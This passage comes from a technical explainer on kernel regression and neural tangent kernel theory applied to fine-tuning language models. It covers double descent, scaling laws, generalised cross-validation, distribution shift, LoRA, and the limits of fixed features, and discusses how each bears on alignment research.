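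Without a ridge, the error falls to 0.63 at about 68 examples, grows without limit as the number approaches 100, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. At 90 examples the model misses only 1% of the signal, but it multiplies the noise by ten. When the number of examples equals the number of directions, exactly one setting of the weights fits the noisy labels. Some combinations of directions hardly vary within the training set, so fitting the noise along them takes huge weights, which produce huge errors on other examples. With fewer examples, many settings fit and the regression picks the one with the smallest weights, while with more examples, no setting fits every label and the noise starts to average out.

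The peak occurs because the model is trained without a ridge. In this example, a ridge of 10 minimises the error at every sample size, and 10 is the ratio of the noise variance to the average target power per direction. With this ridge, the error falls steadily as the sample size grows.

Double descent can occur without noisy labels. Atanasov and colleagues give an example with three groups of eigenvalues (10 of 1, 100 of 0.01 and 10,000 of 0.00001) and a target with more power in the groups with smaller eigenvalues. Test error rises and falls several times as the training set grows, because the groups the model can't yet learn act as noise for the group it is learning.

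### A finite number of random features

A random-feature model with N features has two limited resources, since its features are only a sample of the directions of the full kernel. Song Mei and Andrea Montanari worked out the double descent curve for random ReLU features in 2019. Atanasov and colleagues derive a formula for a broad family of linear random-feature models, and its simplest case extends the example above. With 50 noisy examples, 100 equal directions and more than 50 random features, the test error is

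0.1 + 0.6/(1 − 50/N)

This gives a test error of 3.7 for 60 features, 1.3 for 100, 0.90 for 200 and 0.73 for 1,000. Infinitely many features reproduce the full kernel's 0.70, so using more than 1,000 can reduce the error by at most 0.03. The error also grows very large as N approaches 50 from below. This peak as model size varies is the better-known form of double descent. According to *Ridgeless Regression with Random Features* (Li, Liu and Zhang, 2022), having fewer features than examples acts like an added ridge, which gets stronger as the number of features falls.

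Mei and colleagues prove that adding features stops helping once they outnumber the n training examples by a factor that grows as a small power of n. Past that point, the model learns the part of the target that lies in the directions with the largest kernel eigenvalues, as many as n examples allow, and almost nothing of the rest. No other method based on the same kernel can do better. The proof relies on a clear gap between the eigenvalues of the directions the model can learn and those of the directions it can't. When eigenvalues decline smoothly, the cut-off is less sharp. Atanasov and colleagues identify a regime in which random variation in the features limits how far the error can fall, even though features far outnumber examples.

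### Learning curves that follow power laws

The error of large networks tends to fall as a power of the amount of data or the number of parameters, a pattern researchers call a neural scaling law. The κ equation gives a simple explanation of how such a law could arise.

Suppose the i-th eigenvalue is i^(−α), with α above 1, and there is no ridge. The model learns the roughly κ^(−1/α) directions with eigenvalues above κ. With n training examples, it can learn a number of directions proportional to n, so κ shrinks as n^(−α). Suppose also that the target's power in direction i falls as i^(−1−b). The power beyond the n-th direction, and therefore the test error, then falls as n^(−b). If b exceeds 2α, the small remaining errors in the top directions dominate instead, and the test error falls as n^(−2α).

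The exponent b depends on the target as well as the kernel. Atanasov and colleagues note that the measured exponents for language models are below about 0.1. At an exponent of 0.1, halving the error takes 1,024 times as much data.

With these eigenvalues, the factor in front of the test-error formula approaches α as n grows, so with noisy labels and no ridge, the error levels off at α times the noise variance. For α = 2, the error never falls below twice the noise variance, however much data the model has. A ridge that shrinks at a suitable rate as n grows removes the excess over the noise variance.

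Several groups published richer solvable models in 2024. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan added training time, which let them calculate how best to split a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and longer training. Paquette and co-workers studied the same trade-off for stochastic gradient descent, in which each step uses a small batch of examples, and found several phases. Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz analyzed random features without assuming a particular relation between the numbers of features and examples. Other researchers have since derived scaling laws for students that learn from a weaker teacher's labels.

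*Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (Kramp, Lindner and Helias, 2026) follows the test error throughout training. Its model learns by gradient descent with random noise added to the weights. Directions with large eigenvalues converge first, as in the linearised networks of the previous section, but they no longer evolve independently, because the functions gᵢ overlap in a finite training set and the error in one direction affects the others. On average, this acts as a memory of past errors that slows learning. The test error falls to a minimum and then rises, because the average fit keeps improving while the random fluctuations around it grow. The theory uses the eigenvalues' exponent and the ridge to predict when to stop training.

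Stopping training early has much the same effect as a ridge. Simon and colleagues treat training for a time τ as a ridge with ρ = 1/τ. Early in training, this ridge is much larger than the extra ridge from the weak directions, so κ is about 1/τ whatever the size of the dataset. This could explain why real image classifiers have nearly the same test error early in training on small and large datasets. Kernel regression on handwritten digits reproduced the pattern, and the error curves for different dataset sizes separated about where the theory predicted.

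All these models take the eigenvalues as given. To obtain them for real data, researchers usually build a large table of similarities and compute its eigenvalues numerically. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, avoid this step for kernels that depend only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them. They start from the variances γ₁, γ₂ and so on of the raw data along its principal directions. They propose that the functions gᵢ are close to Hermite polynomials, a standard family suited to Gaussian data. To get each polynomial's eigenvalue, they raise the variance along each direction to the polynomial's degree in that direction, multiply the results together, and multiply by a constant that depends on the kernel and the polynomial's total degree.

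Suppose the constants are all 1 and two data directions have variances 0.5 and 0.1. The cubic function of the first direction has eigenvalue 0.5³ = 0.125, while the linear function of the second has eigenvalue 0.1. The kernel therefore learns a complicated pattern along the high-variance direction before a simple one along the low-variance direction.

Karkada and colleagues proved their proposal for Gaussian data in two limiting cases. They used it to predict learning curves on three image datasets, including ImageNet, from the covariance of the pixels and a polynomial decomposition of the labels. They also found that fully connected networks that learn features learn the polynomials of one dataset in the predicted order. This is encouraging evidence that the order still holds when the kernel approximation fails, although the theory doesn't cover convolutional networks or transformers. Polynomials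 in pixel values are also very different from the model properties that alignment researchers care about.

### Estimating test error from the training data

The test-error formula requires the true eigenvalues and the true target, which nobody has in practice. Generalised cross-validation (GCV), a method from the 1970s, needs only the training data. Its modern justification starts from a companion formula for the error on the training set:

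training error = (ρ/κ)² × test error

The training error and ρ are known, which leaves κ. If μᵢ are the eigenvalues of the training table K divided by n, then the average of ρ/(ρ + μᵢ) over the n eigenvalues is close to ρ/κ. Each term is the share of the labels' variation along one eigenvector that the fit leaves unexplained. The estimate is therefore

test error ≈ training error / (average of ρ/(ρ + μᵢ))²

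The two-point example from the first section shows the arithmetic, though two points are far too few for a reliable estimate. With a ridge of 1, the model predicts 1 and 2 for the labels 1 and 3, so the mean squared training error is 0.5. The average share left unexplained is also 0.5, so GCV estimates the test error as 0.5/0.5² = 2, four times the training error.

In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) proved that GCV is accurate whenever the training table satisfies a standard law of random matrix theory. Their guarantee weakens as the ridge shrinks. GCV also tracked the measured test error closely for kernels they extracted from pretrained image classifiers.

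They also show that, in high dimensions, a noisy regression problem is indistinguishable from a noiseless one with a more complicated target. So a GCV estimate of 0.2 may mean that a fifth of the labels' variation is noise, or that the model has failed to learn a real pattern of that size. The difference matters for safety because more data or a better kernel could reduce the error only in the second case.

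### Rules and facts

Sometimes a model should memorise labels that it could not have predicted. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) gives the example of English verbs, where "jumped" follows a rule and "went" has to be memorised. In the paper's model, inputs are random Gaussian vectors, and most labels follow a simple rule, determined by which side of a fixed plane the input lies on. The remaining fraction ε of the labels, called facts, are coin flips. The training data does not mark which labels are facts.

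During training, the facts act as ordinary label noise that flips a fraction ε/2 of the rule's labels. Unlike in a standard label-noise problem, the model is scored both on its error rate on new inputs, where the rule gives the right answer, and on its error rate on the facts when it sees the same inputs again.

Every nonlinear kernel in the study can recall all the facts if the ridge is zero. For many kernels, however, the lowest error on new inputs requires a positive ridge, which makes the model fail to recall some facts. With squared loss, only a special subset of kernels achieves perfect recall and the best possible generalisation together. The κ equation suggests a reason. Good generalisation on noisy labels needs enough effective regularisation, and the ridge can be zero if the kernel's weak directions supply the right amount. If they supply too little, an explicit ridge has to supply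 the rest, and this prevents the model from fitting every label exactly.

Farné and colleagues then built a version of the task from CIFAR-10 images. Fixed kernels showed the same trade-off, but deeper networks that learned their own features generalised better while still recalling the facts. A kernel model may therefore exaggerate the conflict between following a rule and remembering exceptions to it.

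### Which assumptions safety questions break

All the derivations treat the kernel's features as if they were Gaussian with the same variances. This is provably harmless for some kernels and data, and it works well on images, but Atanasov and colleagues point to low-dimensional problems where it fails. The theorem of Mei and colleagues requires, among other conditions, that the top functions gᵢ are not concentrated on a few inputs. A backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a rare trigger, would violate this condition, because a feature that detects the trigger is zero on almost all inputs and large on a handful.

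The restriction to squared loss is less serious, since other researchers have extended the result to any convex loss, including cross-entropy for a model with fixed features. Averaging over inputs is a bigger problem, because an error of size 1 on one input in a million raises test error by only 0.000001, even if that failure is catastrophic.

The assumption that matters most is that test data come from the same source as the training data. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived a formula that drops it. The fitted function depends only on the training data, so κ and the shares Lᵢ stay the same. What changes is how much each mistake counts. Let Oᵢⱼ be the average of gᵢ(x) gⱼ(x) over the new source of inputs, and let mᵢ = (1 − Lᵢ)vᵢ be the missed part of each coefficient. Their result then rearranges to

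new error = Σ mᵢ mⱼ Oᵢⱼ + (old test error) × (1/n) Σ Lᵢ² Oᵢᵢ

where the first sum runs over all pairs of directions and the new error leaves out any noise in the new labels. If the source has not changed, Oᵢᵢ is 1, Oᵢⱼ is 0 for different directions, and the formula reduces to the earlier one without the test noise.

The kernel in the earlier example has 10 strong and 10,000 weak directions. If a noiseless target has 99% of its power in one strong direction and 1% in one weak direction, the test error after 100 examples is 0.02. If the weak function's mean square is 100 times as large on the inputs the model receives after release, and nothing else changes, the error rises to 0.99. The model learned almost nothing about the weak direction because it hardly mattered during training. GCV would not detect this increase, since it is computed only from the training data.

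A change of source can also reduce the error, if it shifts weight towards inputs that the model already handles well. Canatar and colleagues demonstrated both effects with 1,000 images of handwritten 8s and 9s. They searched for the reweightings of the test images that would most reduce or increase the predicted error, and the errors of trained networks closely followed the predictions. But both test sources in this experiment drew on the same pool of images as the training set, so neither included inputs of a kind that never occurs in training, such as the game level with the coin moved away from the end. Using the formula also requires knowing the new source and the correct answers on it, and developers usually know neither before release.

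The formula is easier to use in an invented setting, where the researcher chooses both sources. Simon and colleagues suggest one such toy problem for safety research, in which the researcher asks whether a kernel model learns the desired function or a simpler but undesirable one.

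## Whether fine-tuning behaves like kernel regression

The formulas for κ and test error apply to a fine-tuned network only if fine-tuning resembles kernel regression with the network's empirical NTK. Papers that report such a resemblance make at least one of three claims:

1. Equal accuracy: kernel regression gets about as many test answers right as fine-tuning does.
2. Linearity: the fine-tuned network gives nearly the same outputs as its linearised model.
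3. Fixed features: the network's gradients, and so its kernel, hardly change during fine-tuning.

A model and its linearised version can be equally accurate even when the other two claims are false. Training fits the earlier one-parameter model h(w) = w² − 1 and its linearised version to the label 3 equally well. But training moves the original model's weight to w = 2, where the linearised model outputs only 2 and the kernel is four times its starting size.

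Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because it depends only on which answer scores highest. Two models can agree on nearly every test question and still disagree on other kinds of input, as the features x and x² did at the input 10. Equal accuracy is therefore not enough for calculating how a fine-tuned model will respond to an unusual prompt.

### Pretrained image classifiers

Wei and colleagues tested equal accuracy on ResNets, a standard family of image classifiers. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, gave them new random output layers and computed their empirical NTKs on other image datasets. They then compared kernel regression with fine-tuning of the whole network and with linear regression on the last layer's activations. The test errors were:

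| Dataset and network | Last layer only | Kernel regression | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 14.0% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 33.9% | 19.0% | 15.9% |
| Flowers-102, ResNet-50 | 9.7% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Food-101, ResNet-101 | 33.7% | 21.3% | 15.3% |

The kernel closes between 66% and 83% of the gap between last-layer regression and fine-tuning. Fixed features can therefore provide most of the benefit of training every layer, as long as they include the gradients of every layer. The kernel still makes between 19% and 56% more errors than fine-tuning. Feature learning may explain the remaining gap, but so may differences in how the two methods fit the data. Because the comparison covers only error rates, it doesn't show whether fine-tuning is linear or keeps its features fixed.

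The same kernels helped explain why pretraining is useful. Wei and colleagues found that the kernel's eigenvalues fall off more slowly after pretraining, though one might expect them to fall faster if pretraining compressed images into a few important directions. On CIFAR-100, the eigenvalues of the ResNet-34 kernel fall roughly as i^(−1.48) with random weights and i^(−1.26) after pretraining. The pretrained kernel spreads its weight over more directions, which by itself would slow learning.

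The pretrained kernel's better fit to the target more than makes up for this. With the best ridge at each sample size n, the error falls as n^(−0.014) for the random network and as n^(−0.124) for the pretrained one. At those rates, halving the error takes about 270 times as much data with the pretrained kernel and more than 10²¹ times as much with the random one. The benefit varies by task. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, pretraining raised the exponent only from 0.166 to 0.188.

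Wei and colleagues also compared GCV with other ways of predicting test error. GCV's correlation with the measured error was about 0.98 or higher in all five of their settings. Many older theoretical bounds depend on the length of the fitted weight vector divided by √n. The correlation of that quantity with test error was between −0.48 and −0.79, so it generally rose as the models got better. The fitted weights grow faster than √n because fitting the target requires ever larger weights in the kernel's weak directions. Estimates that used the eigenvalues but ignored the target had correlations ranging from 0.08 to 0.98.

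### Language models with a few examples per class

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested all three claims on RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter language model pretrained to fill in missing words. They fine-tuned it on 14 classification tasks, mostly with 16 or 64 examples per class, and repeated each experiment on five random samples of the data. A prompt turned every task into a missing-word problem. For film reviews, the prompt adds "It was" and a blank after the review, and the model compares its scores for "great" and "terrible" in the blank.

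Language models usually train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step according to its recent gradients. The NTK describes plain gradient descent, so Malladi and colleagues derived a replacement. Early in training, Adam moves every parameter by about the same amount, in a direction that depends only on the sign of its gradient. A step on the example x′ then changes the output on x in proportion to

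∇f(x) · sign(∇f(x′))

where sign replaces each entry by 1, −1 or 0. In the two-neuron network from earlier, the gradients were (2, 1, 2, 1, −2, −1) for p and (1, 0, 1, 2, 0, 0) for q. Under gradient descent their influence on each other is mutual, with a kernel value of 6. Under the sign rule, a step on q changes the output on p by 5 units, whereas a step on p changes the output on q by only 4. Because ordinary kernel regression needs a symmetric kernel, the team also tried a version that takes signs on both sides. The derivation holds only for early training. In concurrent work, Littwin and Yang found that no kernel describes the later stages of Adam when batches are large.

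Malladi and colleagues set their criteria by hand. The kernel solves a task if it reaches at least 90% of the performance of fine-tuning. Linearity holds if the linearised model, evaluated at the fine-tuned weights, achieves at least half of fine-tuning's improvement. Features count as fixed if the kernel's entries change by less than 200% on average. By these standards, the kernel consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 of those 12 also showed linearity and fixed features.

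The criteria are lenient, since a kernel would pass the test of fixed features even if all its entries doubled. The best cases, such as the film-review dataset SST-2, meet them easily. The pretrained model scores 79.0% on SST-2 without fine-tuning. With 64 examples per class, Adam raises this to 89.3%, and the linearised model at the same weights reaches 88.6%. The linearised model does much worse on MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The pretrained model scores 48.1% and fine-tuning on 16 examples per class raises this to 56.8%, but the linearised model scores only 43.6%, which is lower than with no fine-tuning. The kernel changed by similar amounts in the 16-example runs on both tasks, 45% on SST-2 and 52% on MNLI, so its average change is a poor guide to linearity.

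On AG News, a task of sorting news stories by topic, the kernel nearly matched the accuracy of fine-tuning with Adam at 64 examples per class (85.9% against 86.8%), even though fine-tuning failed the linearity test on all five samples. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a small learning rate could have solved the task with nearly linear training, and that the best-scoring run used a larger one.

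The gap between fine-tuning and the kernel also depends on the amount of data. These are the scores with plain gradient descent, fine-tuning first and kernel second:

| Task | 16 per class | 64 per class | 512 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 89.0 / 88.3 | 89.7 / 89.2 | 92.0 / 91.0 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 73.9 / 73.4 | 82.8 / 79.2 | 89.2 / 80.7 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 59.2 / 53.0 | 68.7 / 60.4 | 78.4 / 67.4 |
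| TREC (types of question) | 80.3 / 56.0 | 93.2 / 77.8 | 97.2 / 88.2 |

On MRPC and MNLI the kernel falls further behind fine-tuning as the number of examples grows, as one would expect if fine-tuning uses the extra examples to improve its features. On TREC the kernel starts far behind and partly catches up. Most practical fine-tuning uses many more than 512 examples, so the results for 16 and 64 examples probably make the kernel look better than it would in practice.

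### Why the prompt matters

The usual alternative to a prompt is a new classification layer on top of the network. On a set of customer reviews with 16 examples per class, fine-tuning scored 93.3% and the kernel 93.2% with a prompt, but with a new layer they scored 86.6% and 67.5%. The prompt's wording also matters. When the team cut the SST-2 prompt down to the blank alone, fine-tuning still reached 88.1%, but the kernel dropped from 88.3% to 78.3%. Fine-tuning can make up for a badly posed task much better than a fixed kernel can.

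Malladi and colleagues support this with a theorem. It assumes that a pretrained network's errors on the new task, before any fine-tuning, vanish as its width goes to infinity. Under this assumption and some technical conditions, fine-tuning with the prompt shows linearity and fixed features in the infinite-width limit. This agrees with the lazy-training ratio of Chizat and colleagues, in which a small starting error also favours linearity. A new output layer violates the assumption because its errors start out large however wide the network is.

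There is little evidence for the assumption itself. The team compared the errors of RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large on nine tasks, but RoBERTa-large is deeper as well as wider. The larger model had a smaller average error on four tasks, the same error on two and a bigger one on three.

The assumption also shapes how the team explains the failures. For TREC, the prompt was just a blank and a colon in front of the question, which may give the model too little information about the task. For MNLI, joining two sentences with the word "Maybe" produces ungrammatical text. These explanations are plausible, but they tried alternative prompts only on six other tasks, so it is unknown whether a better prompt would fix the kernel's failures on TREC or MNLI.

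### Low-rank adaptation

Many developers save memory by fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to W. The dimension that B and A share, called the rank, can be as small as 8. Despite this restriction, LoRA works about as well as full fine-tuning, and Malladi and colleagues use the kernel to explain why.

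Suppose that B starts with random entries and A starts at zero, so BA is zero and the network's outputs are unchanged. Let G be the gradient of the output with respect to W. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to A is BᵀG, and the gradient with respect to B is zero. LoRA's features at the start of training are therefore a random projection of the features of full fine-tuning. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a random projection into enough dimensions nearly preserves the inner products between a given set of vectors. LoRA then has almost the same kernel as full fine-tuning, and if the kernel governs full fine-tuning, both methods learn almost the same function.

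A rank of 8 is low for this argument, because the projected squared length of a gradient can have a typical error of up to 50% for a single weight matrix, although errors partly cancel across the many matrices in a network. Still, in the paper's experiments, gradient descent with rank-8 LoRA performed about as well as full gradient descent on several tasks. The argument covers only tasks on which full fine-tuning behaves like a kernel method, so it can't explain LoRA's success on the others. It also weakens once A has moved away from zero, because B then starts to change and the product BA is no longer linear in the trained parameters.

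### A penalty on distance from the pretrained weights

If fine-tuning isn't always close to linear, one response is to change the training so that it is. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) object that most earlier work simply assumes the network stays near its linearised model. They add a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights, (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², to the loss, and switch the penalty off whenever it might increase the training error. In a linearised model, this is the ridge penalty of kernel ridge regression.

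Let E be the starting error on the training set, and let L and C be upper limits on the slope and curvature of the network's outputs near the pretrained weights. For squared loss, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues prove that after training for a time t, the parameters have moved by at most 2LE(1 − exp(−λt))/λ. This limit never exceeds 2LE/λ, whereas without a penalty it would be 2LEt and grow for ever. The outputs of the network and its linearised model differ on the training set by at most

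2L²E (4CE/λ + 1) (t − (1 − exp(−λt))/λ)

This second bound grows as t² at first and later in proportion to t, even though the parameters stay within a fixed distance of where they started. With L = E = λ = 1 and C = 0.1, it is 0.3 at t = 0.5, 1.0 at t = 1 and 3.2 at t = 2. The last value is useless because neither model's error ever rises above its starting value of 1, so their outputs can't differ by more than 2.

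Part of the bound arises because the proof compares a penalised network with an unpenalised linearised model, and the two would drift apart even if the network were perfectly linear. As λ goes to zero, the bound becomes 4CL²E²t², which in this example is 1.6 at t = 2, half its value with the penalty. But without the penalty, nothing keeps the parameters in the region where L and C are valid. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues suspect that ordinary fine-tuning often contains a similar pull towards the pretrained weights, but they say their analysis covers only the penalised version.

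They tested the penalty on RoBERTa-base with rank-8 LoRA, using cross-entropy and a variant of Adam instead of the squared loss and gradient descent of the theorems. One task was SST-2 and the other was CoLA, in which the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. The gap in this table is the distance between the outputs of the fine-tuned network and those of its linearised model:

| Penalty λ | CoLA: gap | CoLA: accuracy | SST-2: parameter change | SST-2: gap | SST-2: accuracy |
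|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.32 | 80.2% | 0.70 | 3.33 | 93.0% |
| 5 | 1.39 | 80.4% | 0.37 | 2.64 | 91.5% |
| 10 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

Compared with no penalty, the strongest penalty narrows the gap by 28% on CoLA and 39% on SST-2, but lowers accuracy by 5.1 and 2.3 points. A penalty of 10 still narrows the gap, with almost no loss of accuracy. But on SST-2, every penalty tested between 0.1 and 2 made the gap wider than no penalty did, even though the parameters moved less. Smaller movement doesn't guarantee a more linear model, because curvature varies with the direction in which the parameters move.

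The top row of the table is the only direct evidence here about ordinary fine-tuning, and it suggests that the linearised model approximates the network poorly. On SST-2 without a penalty, the KL divergence between their predictions was 0.54, about the same as between a forecast of 98% and a forecast of 53%. Malladi and colleagues, who measured linearity by accuracy, had found the same task and pretrained model to be among the best cases for it. The two studies trained differently, which may explain some of the contrast, but accuracy can also hide large differences in confidence.

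Rahimi Afzal and colleagues predict how well fine-tuning will work from the kernel's condition number, roughly the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, which they compute from 32 examples before training. Tasks with a lower condition number tended to have better results, but there were only a few tasks, and they differ in many other ways. Within a single task, the condition number was much less informative. On IMDb film reviews it ranged from about 10 to 5,899 depending on which weights were trained, while accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues attribute this to changes in the number and type of trained weights, which their calculation ignores. Another likely reason is that the condition number doesn't measure how well the kernel fits the target, which Wei and colleagues found essential.

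### Models with billions of parameters

RoBERTa-base is tiny by current standards, but Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, measured the kernels of two models with about 8 billion parameters, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, during LoRA fine-tuning. The kernels changed mostly in magnitude. When each kernel was treated as a vector, its cosine similarity to the kernel before training stayed above 0.99.

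A kernel that only grows or shrinks makes the network learn the same function at a different speed, but this is a weaker property than linearity. In the one-parameter model h(w) = w² − 1, the kernel for a single input is one number, so the cosine is always exactly 1, even though the linearised model gives the wrong output at the trained weight. Wang and colleagues prove that when the cosine is at least 1 − ε, training matches training with the original kernel after time is rescaled, up to a relative perturbation of at most √(2ε)/(1 − ε). For a cosine of 0.99, this bound is 14%, which is not negligible over a long training run.

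The cosine also depends mainly on the kernel's strongest directions. If a kernel has two directions with eigenvalues 1 and 0.1, and the weaker one disappears, the cosine between the old and new kernels is still 0.995. A rare behaviour may well depend on weak directions, so a high cosine gives little assurance about it.

Their measurement is also approximate. A language model has a separate output for each of the many thousands of word fragments in its vocabulary, and calculating a gradient for each would take too much compute. Wang and colleagues therefore add up all the outputs and take one gradient of the total, which introduces unwanted products between the gradients of different outputs. They found that these gradients are nearly at right angles, with similarities below 0.02, but there are so many pairs that the approximation is accurate only if the unwanted products largely cancel.

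The approximate kernel is nevertheless useful for choosing training data. Wang and colleagues had only about a thousand examples from each specialist field, such as medicine or law, and used the kernel to pick about nine thousand helpful examples from a general collection. Training on the combined data raised average scores by 8.7 points for Llama and 5.1 for Qwen, while training on the specialist examples alone raised them by less than one point. So the kernel at the start of fine-tuning carries information about which examples will help, although choosing data only requires it to rank them.

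In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) study a form in which a language model attempts problems and an automatic checker rewards correct answers. Using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they compared the trained model with the linearised model at the same weights, and the kernel before training with the kernel afterwards. They report that the linearised model is often a good approximation, that the features hardly drift, and that this kind of training mostly stays in the lazy regime.

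Nguyen and colleagues regard this as a limitation of the training, because a model that keeps its old features improves mainly on problems those features already suit. To illustrate, they pretrained a small image classifier on handwritten digits, some much rarer than others, and then trained it further with rewards. When the pretraining data was more uneven, the starting kernel had a worse target fit on the rare digits, and the network took longer to learn them.

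They found that training language models on hard problems did the most to extend what the models could solve, but that long training on these problems made the models forget how to solve easier ones. They attribute the forgetting to large departures from the pretrained features. If they are right, the linear approximation is least reliable when a model learns something new, which is also when new dangerous abilities could appear.

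Other recent work assumes the approximation holds. *LARK* (2026), which proposes a way to select worked solutions for training reasoning models, lists lazy training and a stable kernel among the assumptions of its proof. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) uses the linearised model to bring LoRA closer to full fine-tuning, and cites earlier experiments as support. These assumptions add no evidence for the approximation, and citations like these can make it look better established than it is.

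No published study appears to test all three claims on the same model with billions of parameters and report how the results change over a long supervised run. Such measurements also appear to be missing for the largest commercial models. The experiments in this section used ordinary tasks such as reviews, news and reasoning problems, and fine-tuning that changes a model's safety behaviour may follow a more curved path.

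Anyone who has the weights from before and after fine-tuning can check linearity at the fine-tuned weights with fairly little compute. The linearised output on a given input depends only on the starting output and its initial rate of change as the weights move from their old values towards their new ones. Standard software can calculate both with a few times the compute needed to run the model once. This check measures how linear a finished run was on the inputs tested, but anyone forecasting linearity before training has to rely on similar past runs.

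## Feature learning and what fixed features cannot do

A kernel model gives each direction in feature space a fixed weight that doesn't depend on the training labels. A neural network can change these weights as it trains, so the examples it has already fitted affect how easily it learns the next ones. This change in the kernel during training is called feature learning.

### A kernel that changes

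Take a network that computes f(x) = c (z · x), where x is a pair of inputs, z is a pair of trained weights and c is one more trained number. The derivative of the output with respect to c is z · x, and with respect to z it is cx. The NTK is therefore

Θ(x, x′) = c² (x · x′) + (z · x)(z · x′)

Let the target be the first coordinate of x, and let z start at (0, 0). The kernel initially gives both coordinates the same weight, c². Gradient descent with very small steps keeps c² − ‖z‖² constant, and training on varied inputs ends when cz = (1, 0). These two facts determine the final kernel.

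| Starting c | Starting weight on each coordinate | Final weight on the first coordinate | Final weight on the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100.02 | 100.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 2.00 | 1.01 |

Both versions eventually fit the target perfectly. The one that starts at c = 10 is in the lazy regime, and its kernel hardly changes. The one that starts at c = 0.1 ends with twice as much weight on the relevant coordinate as on the irrelevant one. Its kernel also grows more than a hundredfold, but growth alone would only make the network learn the same functions faster.

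Some papers define feature learning as change in the activations of hidden neurons instead of change in the kernel. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) treats the two as separate properties. If training applied the same rotation to all of a layer's activation vectors, the activations would change but their inner products would not, so a ridge regression on that layer would learn the same function as before. Under the kernel definition, this would not count as feature learning.

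Training every layer is not enough for feature learning either. The NTK includes the gradients of the hidden weights, so it is richer than a random-feature kernel, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still classes NTK training as a fixed-feature theory because those gradients barely change. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) disputes the usual conclusion that lazy networks learn no features. Each neuron in a very wide lazy network changes by a negligible amount, but the changes add up, and the paper uses their total to construct features that evolve during training. The two papers disagree about what counts as a "feature", but the NTK stays fixed in the wide, lazy limit under either definition, so the restrictions on what fixed kernels can do still apply.

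### Wide networks that learn features

Whether a very wide network learns features depends on how its scaling factors vary with width. In a network with one hidden layer of m neurons, multiplying the sum over neurons by 1/√m, as in NTK theory, keeps the kernel fixed during training in the infinite-width limit, while multiplying it by 1/m lets the kernel change.

The mean-field scaling uses the factor 1/m and a learning rate proportional to m. The gradient for each neuron is of order 1/m, so its weights move by order one at any network width, and the kernel changes with them.

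Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, extended the comparison to deep networks. They considered every scheme that sets each layer's multiplier and initial variance, and the overall learning rate, to powers of the width. They proved that if training neither blows up nor stalls, the infinitely wide network either changes its last-layer features or trains with a fixed kernel, but never both. They also derived the maximal update parametrisation (muP), which lets every layer change as much as it can without blowing up. With one hidden layer, muP is equivalent to the mean-field scaling.

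With the default settings of common software, the kernel stays fixed in the infinite-width limit, because the learning rate has to shrink in proportion to 1/width to keep training stable. Real networks with these settings still learn features because their width is finite.

In the fixed-kernel limit, fine-tuning a pretrained network is no different from fine-tuning a random one, according to *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023), which covers Adam and similar optimisers. Yang and Hu tested this on Word2Vec, an early method that learns a vector for each word from raw text, and scored the vectors on analogies such as "man is to woman as what is to queen?". The vectors from the NTK limit were essentially random. The infinitely wide muP network scored higher than both the NTK and finite networks, and the finite networks approached its score as they widened.

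### A limit on every fixed kernel

A standard example of something fixed features learn badly is the parity function. Let the input be d bits, each +1 or −1, with all strings equally likely. Pick k of the positions and multiply the bits there. The result is a k-bit parity, and there are N = C(d, k) of them, one for each choice of positions. Hsu (2025), in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, gives a short proof that no kernel can learn all of them from few examples:

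1. With n training inputs, a kernel's prediction always has the form Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ). Whatever the labels are, the prediction lies in the span of n fixed functions. Let u₁, …, uᵣ be perpendicular functions with mean square one that span the same space, so that r is at most n.
2. Any two different parities are perpendicular. Their product is the parity of the positions that belong to only one of them, and its average over all inputs is zero.
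3. Write ⟨u, p⟩ for the average of u(x)p(x) over all inputs. The best approximation to a parity p within the span has squared error 1 − Σⱼ ⟨uⱼ, p⟩².
4. Add this up over all N parities. Since the parities are perpendicular, the squares ⟨uⱼ, p⟩² for any one uⱼ add up to at most its mean square, which is one. The subtracted terms therefore total at most r, and so at most n.

Dividing by N gives

average squared error ≥ 1 − n/N

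With d = 30 and k = 3, there are 4,060 parities. After 100 examples, the average error of any kernel is at least 0.975, while always predicting zero gives an error of 1. Reducing the average error to 0.1 takes at least 3,654 examples.

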